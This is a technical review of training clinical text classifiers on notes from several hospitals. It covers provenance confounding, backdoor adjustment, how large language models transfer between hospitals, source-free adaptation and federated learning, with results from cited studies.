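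Scoring each hospital separately is a simple check for whether a model is using provenance. The fact that a note comes from UW doesn't help a model rank one UW note above another, so the model in the table would have an AUC of 0.50 at each hospital and 0.63 on the two together. If the pooled score is well above the score at every hospital, the model may be relying on provenance.

### Averaging over the hospitals

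Epidemiologists have a standard method for a similar problem, called backdoor adjustment. Ding's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, illustrates it with chronic kidney disease and death. Older people are more likely to have the disease and to die, so a plain comparison of death rates mixes the effect of the disease with the effect of age. Researchers can instead compare people of the same age and then average the results over the ages in the whole population. The method gets its name because it closes an indirect path from the disease to death, through age.

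For clinical notes, the hospital takes the place of age. Let *x* be the text, *y* the label and *z* the hospital. An ordinary pooled model doesn't ask which hospital a note came from, but the text contains clues, so its prediction amounts to

P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*x*, *z*) P(*z*|*x*)

where the sum runs over the hospitals. The last term is the probability that a note with this wording came from hospital *z*. Backdoor adjustment replaces it with the hospital's overall share of the notes:

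adjusted P(*y*|*x*) = Σ P(*y*|*x*, *z*) P(*z*)

Suppose that a certain wording would mean a 0.6 probability of drug abuse in a UW note and 0.3 in a MIMIC note. With equal weights for the two hospitals, the adjusted probability is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45

If the note also contained a heading that made it 95% likely to come from UW, an ordinary model would give a probability of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.59. With a heading typical of MIMIC instead, it would give about 0.32. The adjusted probability is 0.45 in both cases, as long as the heading is unrelated to drug use within each hospital.

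A team can do this with logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each feature of a note. During training, the hospital is included as one more feature. Its weight can account for the difference in label rates, so less of that difference is likely to affect the weights of words such as "toxic habits". To classify a new note, the model calculates the probability once for each hospital, as if the note came from there, and averages the results, so the note's actual source isn't needed.

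The weights affect the result. If UW had supplied 80% of the notes, the adjusted probability in the example would be 0.54 instead of 0.45, which would move the note across a threshold of 0.5. Changing the weights wouldn't change how a logistic regression of this kind ranks the notes, because the same average applies to all of them.

### What the adjustment gained and lost

To test the adjustment, the researchers had to change the label rates without changing anything else. They kept the training rates fixed and drew test sets from the corpus in which UW and MIMIC had different shares of positive notes. The amount of shift depends on the ratio of the two rates,

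α = P(*y* = 1 | first hospital) / P(*y* = 1 | second hospital)

For example, if the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of notes and 30% of all the notes are positive, an α of 0.4 gives the hospitals positive rates of about 17% and 43%. An α of 2.5 swaps those rates. The overall rate is 30% in both cases, so it can't explain a change in the score.

Ding's dissertation version of the experiment set α to 0.4 in the training data. Ding compared ordinary and adjusted logistic regression, first with a list of the words in each note as input and then with a numerical summary from Sentence-BERT, a language model that represents the meaning of a sentence. Each result is an average over five random samples.

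The adjustment raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.02 to 0.06 when the rates shifted in one direction and lowered it by 0.01 to 0.02 when they shifted in the other. This trade-off is expected, because a model that uses the hospital as a clue performs worse when the link between hospital and label weakens or reverses, and better when the link strengthens. The adjustment prevents the loss but also removes the gain.

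Whether the adjustment is worthwhile depends on how likely the harmful shift is. Using the middle of each range, it gains 0.04 if the shift occurs and loses 0.015 if it doesn't, so it would help on average if the shift had more than about a 27% chance of occurring. With SHAC the chance seems higher than that, because a selection program created much of the gap, which should shrink on ordinary UW notes.

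If Seattle's patients really did use drugs twice as often as Boston's, the case for adjustment would be weaker. A system used only at those two hospitals could reasonably use the difference, just as a doctor considers how common a disease is locally. It would need adjustment mainly if the rates were likely to change.

A more serious limit for anyone interested in a new hospital is that both test sites were also training sites, so the experiment shows what happens when the mixture of known hospitals changes. A third hospital would have its own headings and templates, and neither of the model's two hospital-specific predictions would necessarily suit it. Averaging them seems a sensible default, but these results don't show that it works. The training rates also stayed the same throughout, so a different starting gap might make the gains larger or smaller.

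### Later methods

The same researchers then tested whether representations from foundation models, general models trained on very large amounts of data, would avoid the problem. These representations were somewhat robust without adjustment, but adjustment improved them considerably. A representation that captures the meaning of "undomiciled" can still contain information about which hospital uses the word.

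Ding later developed methods that intervene at other points. DistMatch changes the training data, using altered or resampled copies of texts to remove the difference in label rates between sources. TAPER and DAPPER work inside a language model, where they reduce the effect of a text's source on the model's internal representation of that text. DAPPER has a setting for the strength of this reduction; at zero, the method is ordinary fine-tuning.

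In the dissertation, Ding tested these methods on SHAC and on two other collections, one of distorted thinking, such as catastrophising, and one of online hate speech. Ding judges a method partly by how steeply its score changes as α moves away from its training value. Because a model that is equally bad at every α would show no change, Ding also reports each method's worst score. The methods generally made models' scores steadier, and could also raise them when the shift was extreme. A team facing only a small shift may therefore gain little from them.

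A related method deals with gender instead of hospitals. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, trained one copy of a language model to detect dementia from transcripts of speech and another to detect the speaker's gender. They found the parameters that changed most as the second copy trained, and set some or all of them to zero in the dementia model. This reduced the difference in false alarms between men and women, but made detection slightly less accurate.

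Nothing in the method is specific to gender, so a team could train the second copy to recognise hospitals. But the method might reduce performance more with hospitals if the model uses the same parameters to identify a hospital by its vocabulary and to interpret that vocabulary. Sheng and colleagues also used small datasets, with 480 transcripts for training and 150 for testing in each simulated shift.

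By 2026 the group had built a software library for such experiments. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compared existing training algorithms under simulated changes in the link between source and label, and found that ordinary training was vulnerable to these changes. A team that has pooled its notes can run the same kind of simulation before deployment, because the simulation requires only the labels and each note's source.

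### The same effect in chest X-rays

Medical imaging offers a larger test of how often adding a second hospital's data makes a model worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained models on four public collections of chest X-rays, with nine possible labels. They compared training on one hospital's images with training on two, and tested both models at the same two hospitals. For each model, they calculated accuracy separately for patients with and without the disease at each hospital, and took the lowest of the four figures.

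Adding the second hospital lowered that figure in 47 of 108 comparisons, or 43%, even though the added images came from one of the test hospitals. When the team kept the total number of images fixed, the share rose to 51%. The harm was usually greater when the disease was rarer at the added hospital.

In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for patients whose labels could be guessed from the hospital and fell for the others, as expected if the model used the hospital as a shortcut. The clues were easy to find, since a network could tell two of the collections from the other two almost perfectly from a patch of eight by eight pixels. Some of the harm may have a simpler cause, though. A model trained on more healthy patients tends to predict disease less often, so it misses more sick patients at any fixed threshold.

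The obvious remedy is to discard images until the disease is equally common at both hospitals. This improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but only 33 of those 45 then beat the model trained on one hospital. Compton and colleagues used a demanding measure, the worst group's accuracy, which can fall while average accuracy rises. The percentages shouldn't be applied to clinical notes, for which no comparable survey exists. The comparison does show that this kind of harm can occur even when the training data includes the target hospital.

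### When a model should know the hospital

When label rates differ between hospitals, the aim is to keep a note's origin from influencing the model's answer, but if the hospitals used incompatible labeling guidelines, the model may need the note's origin to determine which guideline applies.

Backdoor adjustment would handle the "a fever" problem badly. Suppose the probability of starting the phrase at "a" is 0.95 under the i2b2 guideline and 0.05 under Mayo's. Averaging them with equal weights gives 0.50, which is wrong for both corpora. A tagger for Mayo's notes should use 0.05. It could do so if the team gave it each note's source as an input and let it learn a separate probability for each guideline, or if the team edited the labels first.

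Differences in definition can also look like differences in label rates. If one hospital's annotators count past drug use as positive and another's count only current use, the first hospital will have more positive notes even if the patients are identical. Adjusting for the hospital would then produce a compromise definition that neither hospital uses.

A team can distinguish these cases before pooling the data. Annotators from both hospitals can label the same few dozen notes, preferably some from each site. If they disagree in a consistent way, the guidelines need attention first. If they agree but the label rates in the two corpora differ widely, the team can next check how each hospital selected its notes, because the gap may disappear in random samples.

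## Do large language models make multi-site training unnecessary?

Much of the case for multi-site training is that hospitals use different words for the same thing. A small model trained on notes from Boston may need notes from Seattle to learn that "undomiciled" means homeless. A large language model (LLM), a general text model trained on a very large corpus, has almost certainly seen both words already, along with many of the abbreviations and misspellings that older systems mishandle. It can also attempt a task from written instructions alone, without labelled notes from any hospital. If hospitals differed only in wording, training an LLM on a second hospital's notes would add little.

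But hospitals also differ in their templates, in what their staff leave out and in how their annotators define a label, and general knowledge of language doesn't resolve these differences. For example, an instruction to find patients with unstable housing doesn't specify whether to count somebody who is staying with a sister after a divorce. A team can fine-tune a model on one hospital's labels to teach it that hospital's definition, but the model may also pick up other patterns specific to that hospital.

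How exposed a model is to one hospital's habits depends on how the team uses it:

| Use | What the team does | What it needs from a hospital | How local habits can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Writes instructions, sometimes with a few worked examples | No training labels | Through the instructions and examples |
| Fine-tuning | Continues training on labelled notes | Often hundreds or thousands of labels | Through the labels and the notes themselves |
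| Local pretraining | Continues training on unlabelled notes before teaching the model any task | A large collection of notes | Through vocabulary and style |

One system can combine all three. The evidence that a single hospital is enough is strongest for pretraining and much weaker for fine-tuning.

### Does it matter whose notes a model was pretrained on?

Many publicly available clinical language models were trained on MIMIC-III, so a New York hospital that uses one is relying on notes from Boston. In *Clinically relevant pretraining is all you need*, Bear Don't Walk, Sun and colleagues (2021) tested whether this matters. They started with PubMedBERT, a BERT model trained on biomedical articles, and further pretrained a separate version on each of three collections: intensive care notes from MIMIC, intensive care notes from Columbia University's medical centre in New York, and a general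 selection of Columbia's notes. Each collection had about 255 million tokens, so no version had the advantage of more text.

The team then fine-tuned each version at each hospital for two tasks, assigning diagnosis codes and classifying social and behavioural details such as housing and smoking. Both tasks could plausibly have favoured local pretraining, because the two hospitals shared only 24 of their 50 most common codes and descriptions of social circumstances are full of local references.

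Pretraining on clinical notes beat PubMedBERT and ordinary BERT in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. It made no significant difference which hospital supplied the notes. Matching the type of ward may have helped with diagnosis codes. The model pretrained on Columbia's intensive care notes did a little better on MIMIC's intensive care patients than the model pretrained on Columbia's general notes, and a little worse on Columbia's mixed patients. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues considered these differences too small to be meaningful.

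This evidence is fairly strong for diagnosis codes, where the test sets contained thousands of notes. It is weak for social circumstances at the Boston hospital, where the team had only 91 notes for training and 56 for testing, so they could easily have missed a useful advantage from local pretraining. But in the breast cancer study by Zhou and colleagues, pretraining on Mayo's own documents also added very little once the models had trained on Mayo's labels.

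In both comparisons, the models had labels from the hospital where they were tested, so neither result applies to a finished system at a new hospital. Bear Don't Walk and colleagues say that a model specialised for one task probably still needs adapting when it moves to another hospital. A hospital can use a pretrained model without worrying much about whose notes it was trained on, but using a model fine-tuned elsewhere is riskier.

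### Diagnosis codes at two Taiwanese hospitals

The largest of these losses after fine-tuning come from medical coding. In *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned several models on about 100,000 discharge summaries from a university hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, and tested them without retraining at MacKay Memorial Hospital in Taitung. Most teams can't label nearly that many summaries, but here professional coders had already assigned the codes for routine use.

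The best model was BioMistral, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on biomedical text before the team fine-tuned it. The scores are F1 over all codes, and the first two for Taitung are calculated from other figures the team reports.

| Model fine-tuned in Kaohsiung | Later notes from Kaohsiung | Notes from Taitung |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.421 | Below 0.17 |
| BioMistral | 0.754 | About 0.57 |
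| BioMistral, near-duplicate training notes removed | 0.764 | 0.626 |
| The same, using every section of the summary | 0.779 | 0.636 |

The larger model kept much more of its performance than BERT, whose precision fell from 0.875 to 0.137. A drop that sharp may have a mundane cause, such as a difference in formatting, but the result fits the idea that broad pretraining makes a model less fragile. The best version of BioMistral still lost 0.14 between the two hospitals, although their summaries followed Taiwan's national template and had the same named sections. F1 fell even on the 50 most common codes, from 0.920 to 0.757.

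The passage of time explains little of this. The model scored 0.802 on held-out notes from its training period, which ended in March 2021, and still scored 0.779 in Kaohsiung on notes from late 2024. The later score may be inflated, though, because the hospital's coders were already using an earlier version of the system when they coded those notes, and its suggestions could have influenced them.

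Some of the loss in Taitung may also come from coders disagreeing. Taiwan's version of the coding system has about 71,900 diagnosis codes, and two coding departments can reasonably assign different codes to the same patient. Dai and colleagues didn't train a model on Taitung's own summaries, so we can't tell how well any model could have matched Taitung's coders.

Their most interesting result for multi-site training came from removing near-duplicate summaries from the training data. Hospitals write many of these, for instance when patients return for another round of chemotherapy. When two summaries had exactly the same codes and very similar text, the team kept the one with less predictable wording or, if they were about equally predictable, the longer one. This removed about 15% of the training set. F1 rose by 0.01 on later notes from Kaohsiung and by about 0.06 in Taitung.

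A likely explanation is that the repeated summaries had been teaching the model Kaohsiung's stock phrases, which were of little use in Taitung. It's worth checking whether the gain survives retraining, since the team doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. If it does, a hospital with plenty of notes can get some of the benefit of variety by discarding its most repetitive ones, without needing notes from a second hospital.

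### From German sleep notes to English discharge summaries

*Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (Deng, Dennstädt and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller loss. The team fine-tuned the LLM Mistral-24B to find six conditions, including diabetes, high blood pressure and stroke, in the records of a sleep clinic in Bern, Switzerland. The model's macro F1 was 0.92 on 250 Bern records that two doctors had labelled, with a third settling disagreements. Without further training, it scored 0.88 on 250 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV.

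The two tests differed in hospital, specialty, document type and language, which changed from German to English. Rules written for German notes would have found very little in the English ones. The small loss is therefore a good argument for broad pretraining, at least for common conditions that doctors usually name outright.

However, with 250 documents in each test, chance alone could account for a good part of the 0.04 loss. The labels also came from different sources, since doctors read the Bern records but the MIMIC labels came from the diagnosis codes assigned to each hospital stay. If a patient's codes included high blood pressure and the summary never mentioned it, the model would be marked wrong for reading the text correctly. Such mismatches would lower recall, where most of the loss occurred. On the other hand, the team used the codes to select the summaries, which would have raised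 F1 if it made the six conditions more common in the sample.

Deng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned a pattern specific to Bern. Doctors there often list a patient's risk factors together in one section, particularly after a stroke, and the model may have come to rely on that grouping. Testing this would require running the original Mistral model on the same MIMIC summaries with the same instructions. If it found more of the conditions than the fine-tuned version, fine-tuning would have made the model worse at this task. The team reports MIMIC results only for the fine-tuned model.

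Language differences also arise in structured data. In *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model*, translating the Dutch and German entries in seven databases into English gave more reliable results than using a multilingual model. Training on the pooled databases still worked better than training on just one. But those records consist of laboratory results, drugs and similar entries rather than clinical notes.

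### Social circumstances, with some machine-written help

The losses were even larger in *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. The team fine-tuned versions of Flan-T5, an open model from Google, to recognise six topics in sentences from the notes of radiotherapy patients in Boston: employment, housing, transport, parental status, relationships and social support. One version of the task covered any mention of these topics, and the other covered only problems, such as a lost job.

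The researchers tested the best models on notes from immunotherapy patients in the same hospital system, and on MIMIC-III, which comes from a different Boston hospital. They also tried adding 1,800 training sentences that GPT-3.5 had written. These are macro F1 scores:

| Task | Training sentences | Radiotherapy | Immunotherapy | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | From real notes | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
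| Any mention | Real and machine-written | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Problems only | From real notes | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Problems only | Real and machine-written | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Testing on notes from other cancer patients in the same system made little consistent difference, but every model did worse on MIMIC. As in the other studies, differences in patients and documents could explain part of that loss, because intensive care notes describe people in a very different situation from radiotherapy patients. The loss also varied by category. F1 for any mention of a relationship fell only from 0.93 on the immunotherapy notes to 0.91 on MIMIC, presumably because "married" and "wife" are common words everywhere. F1 for employment fell from 0.83 to 0.65.

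The machine-written sentences lowered F1 on MIMIC by 0.02, though they had helped smaller models considerably on the radiotherapy notes. This suggests that lack of variety in the wording was not the main problem on MIMIC. GPT-3.5 could generate new ways to say that a patient had lost a job, but it had no information about how staff at the MIMIC hospital record it. A newer model might generate more useful examples. Gabriel, Litake and colleagues (2024), in *On the development and validation of large language model-based classifiers*, also used generated text to add social determinants to their training data. They tested their classifiers on MIMIC-III and their own hospital's records, and they consider the results promising.

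Artificial text is more of a problem when it replaces notes from a second hospital in the test. In *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* (Bazoge, Constant dit Beaufils and colleagues, 2025), researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5 on social history sections from Nantes University Hospital. Two of their additional test sets were 340 sections invented by a physician and 364 American sections translated into French by GPT-4o. The team could publish these sets, unlike real patients' notes. But neither set contains the shorthand or templates of another French hospital, so a good score on them would be weak evidence that the model would work at a hospital in Lyon, for example.

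The team's other test set was 400 complete notes from Nantes itself, on patients with tuberculosis or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. According to the researchers' error analysis, training on social history sections alone had made the model less general. A hospital can address this limit with its own notes by labelling more than one section.

None of the teams in Bern, Kaohsiung or Boston also fine-tuned the same LLM on labels from a second hospital. Their results show that fine-tuned LLMs can lose accuracy at a new hospital, but not how much of that loss multi-site training would prevent.

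### Reports in another hospital's style

An LLM that writes reports can pick up a hospital's habits even when nobody changes the LLM itself. Pradeepkumar, Chen and Sun (2026), in *Neural Signals Generate Clinical Notes in the Wild*, built a system that drafts reports on electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It connects an existing model that processes EEGs with an existing LLM, Qwen3-4B. The researchers left both models unchanged and trained only the component that passes information from one to the other, which has about 1.5 million parameters, compared with the LLM's four billion.

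They trained one version on recordings and reports from Massachusetts General Hospital and another on those from Brigham and Women's Hospital, also in Boston, then tested both at Massachusetts General. One of their measures, ROUGE-1, counts the words the draft shares with the real report. Another, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare the words' meanings, so it gives credit for synonyms. The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which Qwen3-4B wrote reports from the patient's history without any information from the EEG.

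| System, tested at Massachusetts General | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at Massachusetts General | 0.557 | 0.870 |
| Trained at Brigham and Women's | 0.359 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-4B without the EEG | 0.304 | 0.798 |

Changing the training hospital lowered ROUGE-1 by 36% but BERTScore by only 8%. Pradeepkumar and colleagues conclude that the system kept much of the reports' meaning and lost mainly the local style. Massachusetts General's reports have more sections than the other hospital's, so the system's training data lacked some of the sections it was supposed to write.

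The last row makes that conclusion doubtful. A model given no information from the EEG recording scored 0.798 on meaning, so 0.802 is barely an improvement. The locally trained system beat that model by 0.072, but the system from the other hospital beat it by only 0.004, a loss of about 94% of the advantage. The corresponding loss on word overlap was about 78%, so by this measure the meaning score held up worse than the wording score.

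EEG reports use similar vocabulary whatever they conclude, which is probably why BERTScore starts so high. "No epileptiform activity" and "frequent epileptiform activity" share most of their words but have opposite implications for the patient. The cross-site scores also varied more from report to report, so a minority of very bad drafts may have pulled the average down while many others were fine. Six experts rated drafts for clinical correctness elsewhere in the study, and having them rate the cross-site drafts would be a better test than either automatic score.

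### Can prompting avoid the problem?

Prompting should lose less accuracy between hospitals than fine-tuning, even if it starts from a lower score, because a prompted model hasn't learned one hospital's labelling habits from its labels. A team could test this by comparing one model's accuracy on notes from an unseen hospital when it is given only instructions, when it is fine-tuned on notes from one other hospital, and when it is fine-tuned on the same total number of notes from two other hospitals. If the prompted model did as well as the one fine-tuned on two hospitals, multi-site training would be unnecessary for that task.

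Guevara and colleagues compared prompted GPT-4 with a fine-tuned Flan-T5, but they tested both on invented sentences. For finding problems, GPT-4 had a macro F1 of 0.84 with instructions alone and 0.90 with ten examples, while Flan-T5 had 0.86. For finding any mention, Flan-T5 scored 0.92 and GPT-4 scored 0.88. There were so few sentences that the confidence intervals overlapped widely. The sentences were also much easier than real notes. The fine-tuned model scored 0.86 on them, but 0.69 on notes from its own hospital and 0.53 on MIMIC.

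These figures don't indicate how well current models would do. They also can't show whether prompting transfers better between hospitals, because the sentences were invented rather than taken from hospital notes. In a more relevant experiment, the team added a patient's race or gender to sentences where it should have made no difference, and checked whether the model's answer changed. When the task was to find problems, the prompted models' answers changed for 18.2% of sentences and the fine-tuned model's for 9.9%. This suggests that an irrelevant line in a hospital's template might also change a model's answer. Newer models may be more consistent, but other teams can easily repeat the check with their own templates.

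Local habits can also get into the prompt. The Bern team found that its model sometimes missed high blood pressure and abnormal blood fats, which doctors might record only by mentioning a drug such as a statin. The team added lists of synonyms and abbreviations to the prompt, along with counter-examples for phrases such as "no history of hypertension". Most of these additions would be useful in other hospitals. But a prompt that a team has revised against one hospital's errors resembles a set of rules developed there, and it needs an external test for the same reason.

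How a team organises its prompts can also affect performance. In Bern, the researchers had the model classify each broad condition before its subtypes and added steps to catch contradictions. Macro F1 was 0.923 with the full procedure and 0.906 when the model classified everything at once. That difference is nearly half the size of the loss between Bern and Boston, so a comparison of hospitals has to use the same prompts.

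Prompting removes the need for training labels, but a hospital still needs labels to check the model's answers. Suppose a hospital wants to measure a prompted model's recall for self-harm, and the true figure is 0.85. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.78 to 0.92. At the Melbourne hospital that Rozova and colleagues studied, 1.4% of triage notes described self-harm. At that rate, finding 100 cases in a random sample would mean reading about 7,100 notes. This would take more than 140 hours at the labelling speed they estimated, seven times as long as labelling 1,000 notes for training.

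A hospital could reduce the work by checking a larger share of the notes that the model flags, as long as it weights the results properly and avoids the recall problem in the Florida study. A common condition such as diabetes would take much less work anyway, but for rare findings, prompting moves most of the labelling from training to testing.

### What better reading can't recover

A model can extract everything correctly from a hospital's notes and still describe the hospital's patients poorly. In *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined SODA, a system that the University of Florida had built by fine-tuning language models, notably GatorTron, to find social determinants of health. SODA's F1 had been above 0.90 in earlier tests on text that experts had labelled. The researchers now compared its output with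 414 patients' answers to a confidential survey.

| Problem | Patients who reported it | Patients SODA flagged | Share of reporting patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol use | 60 | 199 | 55% |
| Financial difficulty | 177 | 58 | 16% |
| Lack of transport | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Unstable housing | 22 | 0 | 0% |

The notes and the survey came from the same health system, so a move between hospitals can't explain the gap. Some patients had presumably never told a doctor about the problem, or the doctor hadn't written it down. Other notes contradicted the survey. A patient who reported drug use to the researchers might have "Drug use: No" in the record, and a system that extracted the "No" would have read the note correctly. SODA also missed some information that was in the notes.

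Part of the disagreement came from different definitions. The survey counted regular drinking, for example, while SODA's results counted a patient if any note in the year contained a relevant mention of alcohol use. Two questionnaires about the same problems also disagreed. Of the 22 patients who reported unstable housing in the confidential survey, only three also reported it in the health system's questionnaire, which patients fill in as part of their care. The survey is therefore an imperfect standard, and Wang and colleagues don't estimate how much of the gap came from SODA's errors.

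A more capable LLM would find the information that SODA missed, but neither it nor a model trained on notes from 20 hospitals could find a problem that nobody recorded. Where hospitals differ in how often staff ask about housing or money, the remedy is to ask patients more consistently.

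## How can hospitals train together when notes cannot be shared?

Pooled training requires hospitals to copy their notes to one place, which is slow even when they all agree. In the COVID-19 study by Liu and colleagues, collecting the notes took four months because each hospital had to de-identify its own first. Laparra and colleagues point out that the receiving hospital's lawyers may also have to review the agreement. A corpus can disappear when its funding ends, because its owners can't simply put it in the public domain.

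The same 2020 paper classifies the ways of adapting a model to a new hospital by what each side can share. The source hospital may share labelled text, labelled features (values extracted from the text, such as word counts) or only a trained model. The target hospital has unlabelled notes and perhaps a few labelled ones. If it receives only a model, it may also send one back. For example, the target can train a language model on its own notes, and the source can use that model to select the training examples most like the target's notes.

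In nearly all the research that Laparra and colleagues found, the source was assumed to be able to share labelled text or features. They consider it most realistic for hospitals that the source can share only a model, but they found only four kinds of method for that case.

Adding hand-written rules and repeated model updates to their list gives five options:

| What leaves the source hospital | What others can do with it | Main obstacle |
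|---|---|---|
| De-identified notes with labels | Pool them, or train on them in any other way | Approvals, legal agreements and missed identifiers |
| Labelled features or coded records | Train a model that uses those features | The features may omit something useful |
| Hand-written rules | Run, read and edit them | Somebody has to write them |
| A trained model | Use it as it is or adapt it | The original notes aren't available for further training |
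| Repeated model updates | Help to train a shared model | Each hospital needs computing equipment and usually labels |

Sharing features generally rules out neural networks, which learn their own features from raw text. It also limits a model to features chosen in advance. For example, if the source hospital counts only words from a medical dictionary, the target hospital won't receive the name of a homeless shelter.

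Rules are the easiest to share because they need not contain any patient's text. Some also work well at other hospitals, as Pittsburgh's influenza rules did in Utah. Liu and colleagues also see an advantage in rules when few outside notes are available. A person can read 20 notes and add a missing phrase, whereas a neural network may need many more examples to learn it.

### Sharing a model but not its training notes

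*SemEval-2021 Task 10* (Laparra, Su and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that tested how well teams could adapt a hospital's model without access to the hospital's notes. The organisers had 10,259 labelled mentions of symptoms, diseases and procedures from Mayo Clinic notes. They couldn't distribute the notes, but because the notes were de-identified, they had approval to distribute a model trained on them.

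The task was to recognise negated mentions, such as "diarrhea" in "Has no diarrhea". The organisers tested the systems on 9,580 mentions from MIMIC-III, a tenth of them negated. Entrants also received more than 600,000 unlabelled MIMIC mentions and could use labelled notes from Partners HealthCare, another Boston organisation.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 on MIMIC notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo model, unchanged | 0.917 | 0.516 | 0.660 |
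| Mayo model, fine-tuned on Partners labels | 0.908 | 0.611 | 0.730 |
| Best entry | 0.902 | 0.756 | 0.822 |

The second row shows the result of multi-site training at a hospital that supplied no labels. Adding the Partners notes raised F1 by 0.07, but it also more than doubled the negated examples, from 902 to 2,017. The organisers didn't train a model on the Partners notes alone, so those notes may have been a better source than Mayo's. The unchanged Mayo model scored 0.834 on the Partners notes, so its accuracy depended heavily on which Boston institution received it.

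Most entrants used self-training, in which the model labels the target's notes and then trains further on the labels it assigned most confidently. This can go wrong because errors in the first set of labels become training examples for the next round, and because the confident examples tend to be the ones the model could already handle. Seven of the eight entries beat the unchanged Mayo model, but only four beat the version fine-tuned on Partners labels. One self-trained entry scored 0.578, well below the model it started from.

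*MedAI at SemEval-2021 Task 10* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports how the winning team improved the Mayo model's score. The model scored 0.685 after the team cleaned up the text, and 0.724 after further training to predict hidden words in MIMIC's unlabelled notes. The largest gain, to 0.822, came when the team added its own knowledge of negation. It listed phrases such as "no evidence of" and "be ruled out", and wrote rules that produced about 50,000 artificial examples by treating a noun within three words of such a phrase as negated.

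Most of the improvement therefore came from rules about English that would be useful at almost any hospital. The Mayo model missed nearly half of the negated mentions, although the negated test examples used only "deny", "none", "no", "not" and "without", so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain the errors. Long lists were one difficulty, and even the winning system failed to connect "denies" with the last item in a list of symptoms, possibly because its artificial examples never spanned more than three words.

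Gains were smaller on the competition's other task, finding time expressions. The best entry raised F1 from 0.794 to 0.815, but the target texts were reports on food security rather than clinical notes.

Su, Zhao and Bethard (2022), in *A Comparison of Strategies for Source-Free Domain Adaptation*, later compared the main methods on both tasks. Self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels, was unreliable, and so was creating extra examples by altering existing ones. Labelling target examples chosen by active learning helped consistently. A hospital that receives a model would therefore do better to label a few well-chosen notes than to train the model on its own labels.

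### How federated learning works

Federated learning lets hospitals train one model together while each keeps its notes. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *An in-depth evaluation of federated learning on biomedical natural language processing*, describe the standard cycle, which runs as follows:

1. A server sends every hospital the same model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own labelled notes.
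3. Each hospital sends its new parameters to the server.
4. The server averages the parameters and sends out the resulting model for the next round.

In the most common version, called federated averaging, the new parameters are

*w* = Σ *p*ᵢ*w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is hospital *i*'s set of parameters and *p*ᵢ is usually its share of the training examples. Suppose hospital A has 1,000 notes and hospital B has 250. After local training, a certain parameter is 0.50 in A's copy and 0.20 in B's. The server sets it to 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 0.44. As in pooled training, the hospital with the most notes has the most influence.

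A federated model can still differ from one trained on pooled notes. A pooled model learns from a mixture of hospitals throughout training, while each federated copy may go through all of one hospital's notes several times before the server averages it with the others. If the hospitals' notes are very different, the copies' weights diverge, and the averaged model may not work well for any of the hospitals.

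A variant called FedProx limits this by adding a penalty to each hospital's training error:

(μ/2) × ‖*w* − *w*(server)‖²

The penalty grows as the local copy moves away from the model the server sent, and μ sets how strong the penalty is. Peng and colleagues tested it on two collections of biomedical text with labelled gene names. F1 was 0.964 with pooled training and 0.934 with ordinary federated averaging. A very weak penalty raised the federated score to 0.944, closing a third of the gap, but the strongest one lowered it to 0.880, more than doubling the gap.

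### Artificial hospitals and real ones

Peng and colleagues ran most of their experiments on simulated hospitals. They divided a corpus of discharge summaries at random into ten parts and trained models to find details of drug treatment. For BERT, a pretrained model, F1 averaged 0.828 when each model learned from one part, 0.877 with federated training and 0.879 with pooled training. The corresponding scores for an older, smaller recurrent network were 0.729, 0.782 and 0.834. Federated training closed nearly all of the gap between single-part and pooled training for BERT, but only half of it for the recurrent network.

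Random parts of one corpus have similar wording, templates and label rates. The experiment is good evidence that averaging works for ten small datasets, but it doesn't test whether it works for ten hospitals whose notes differ in these ways.

Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Deep Contextualized Language Model for International Classification of Diseases*, used three real hospitals in Taiwan. They trained a BERT model to assign diagnosis codes to discharge notes, with over 620,000 notes in total. These are the F1 scores at each hospital:

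| Training | Far Eastern Memorial | National Taiwan University | Taipei Veterans General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far Eastern Memorial only | 0.741 | 0.512 | 0.160 |
| National Taiwan University only | 0.558 | 0.771 | 0.159 |
| Taipei Veterans General only | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.569 |
| Federated, all three | 0.710 | 0.614 | 0.554 |

The federated model had the best average score, 0.614, compared with 0.252 to 0.535 for the local models. But each hospital's own model did better on that hospital's notes, by 0.157 at National Taiwan University Hospital and by 0.031 and 0.016 at the other two. A hospital that wanted a system only for itself would have had no reason to use the federated model, at least without fine-tuning it locally.

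Chen and colleagues did not train a model on pooled data, so the losses could come from averaging or from making one model serve three hospitals. Taipei Veterans General also had a very different distribution of codes. All three hospitals contributed to the federated model, so the study doesn't show how well that model would work at a fourth.

Federated training took about a week, compared with two days for local training. The hospitals had to send a model of roughly 859 megabytes back and forth, and the faster computers had to wait for the slowest one.

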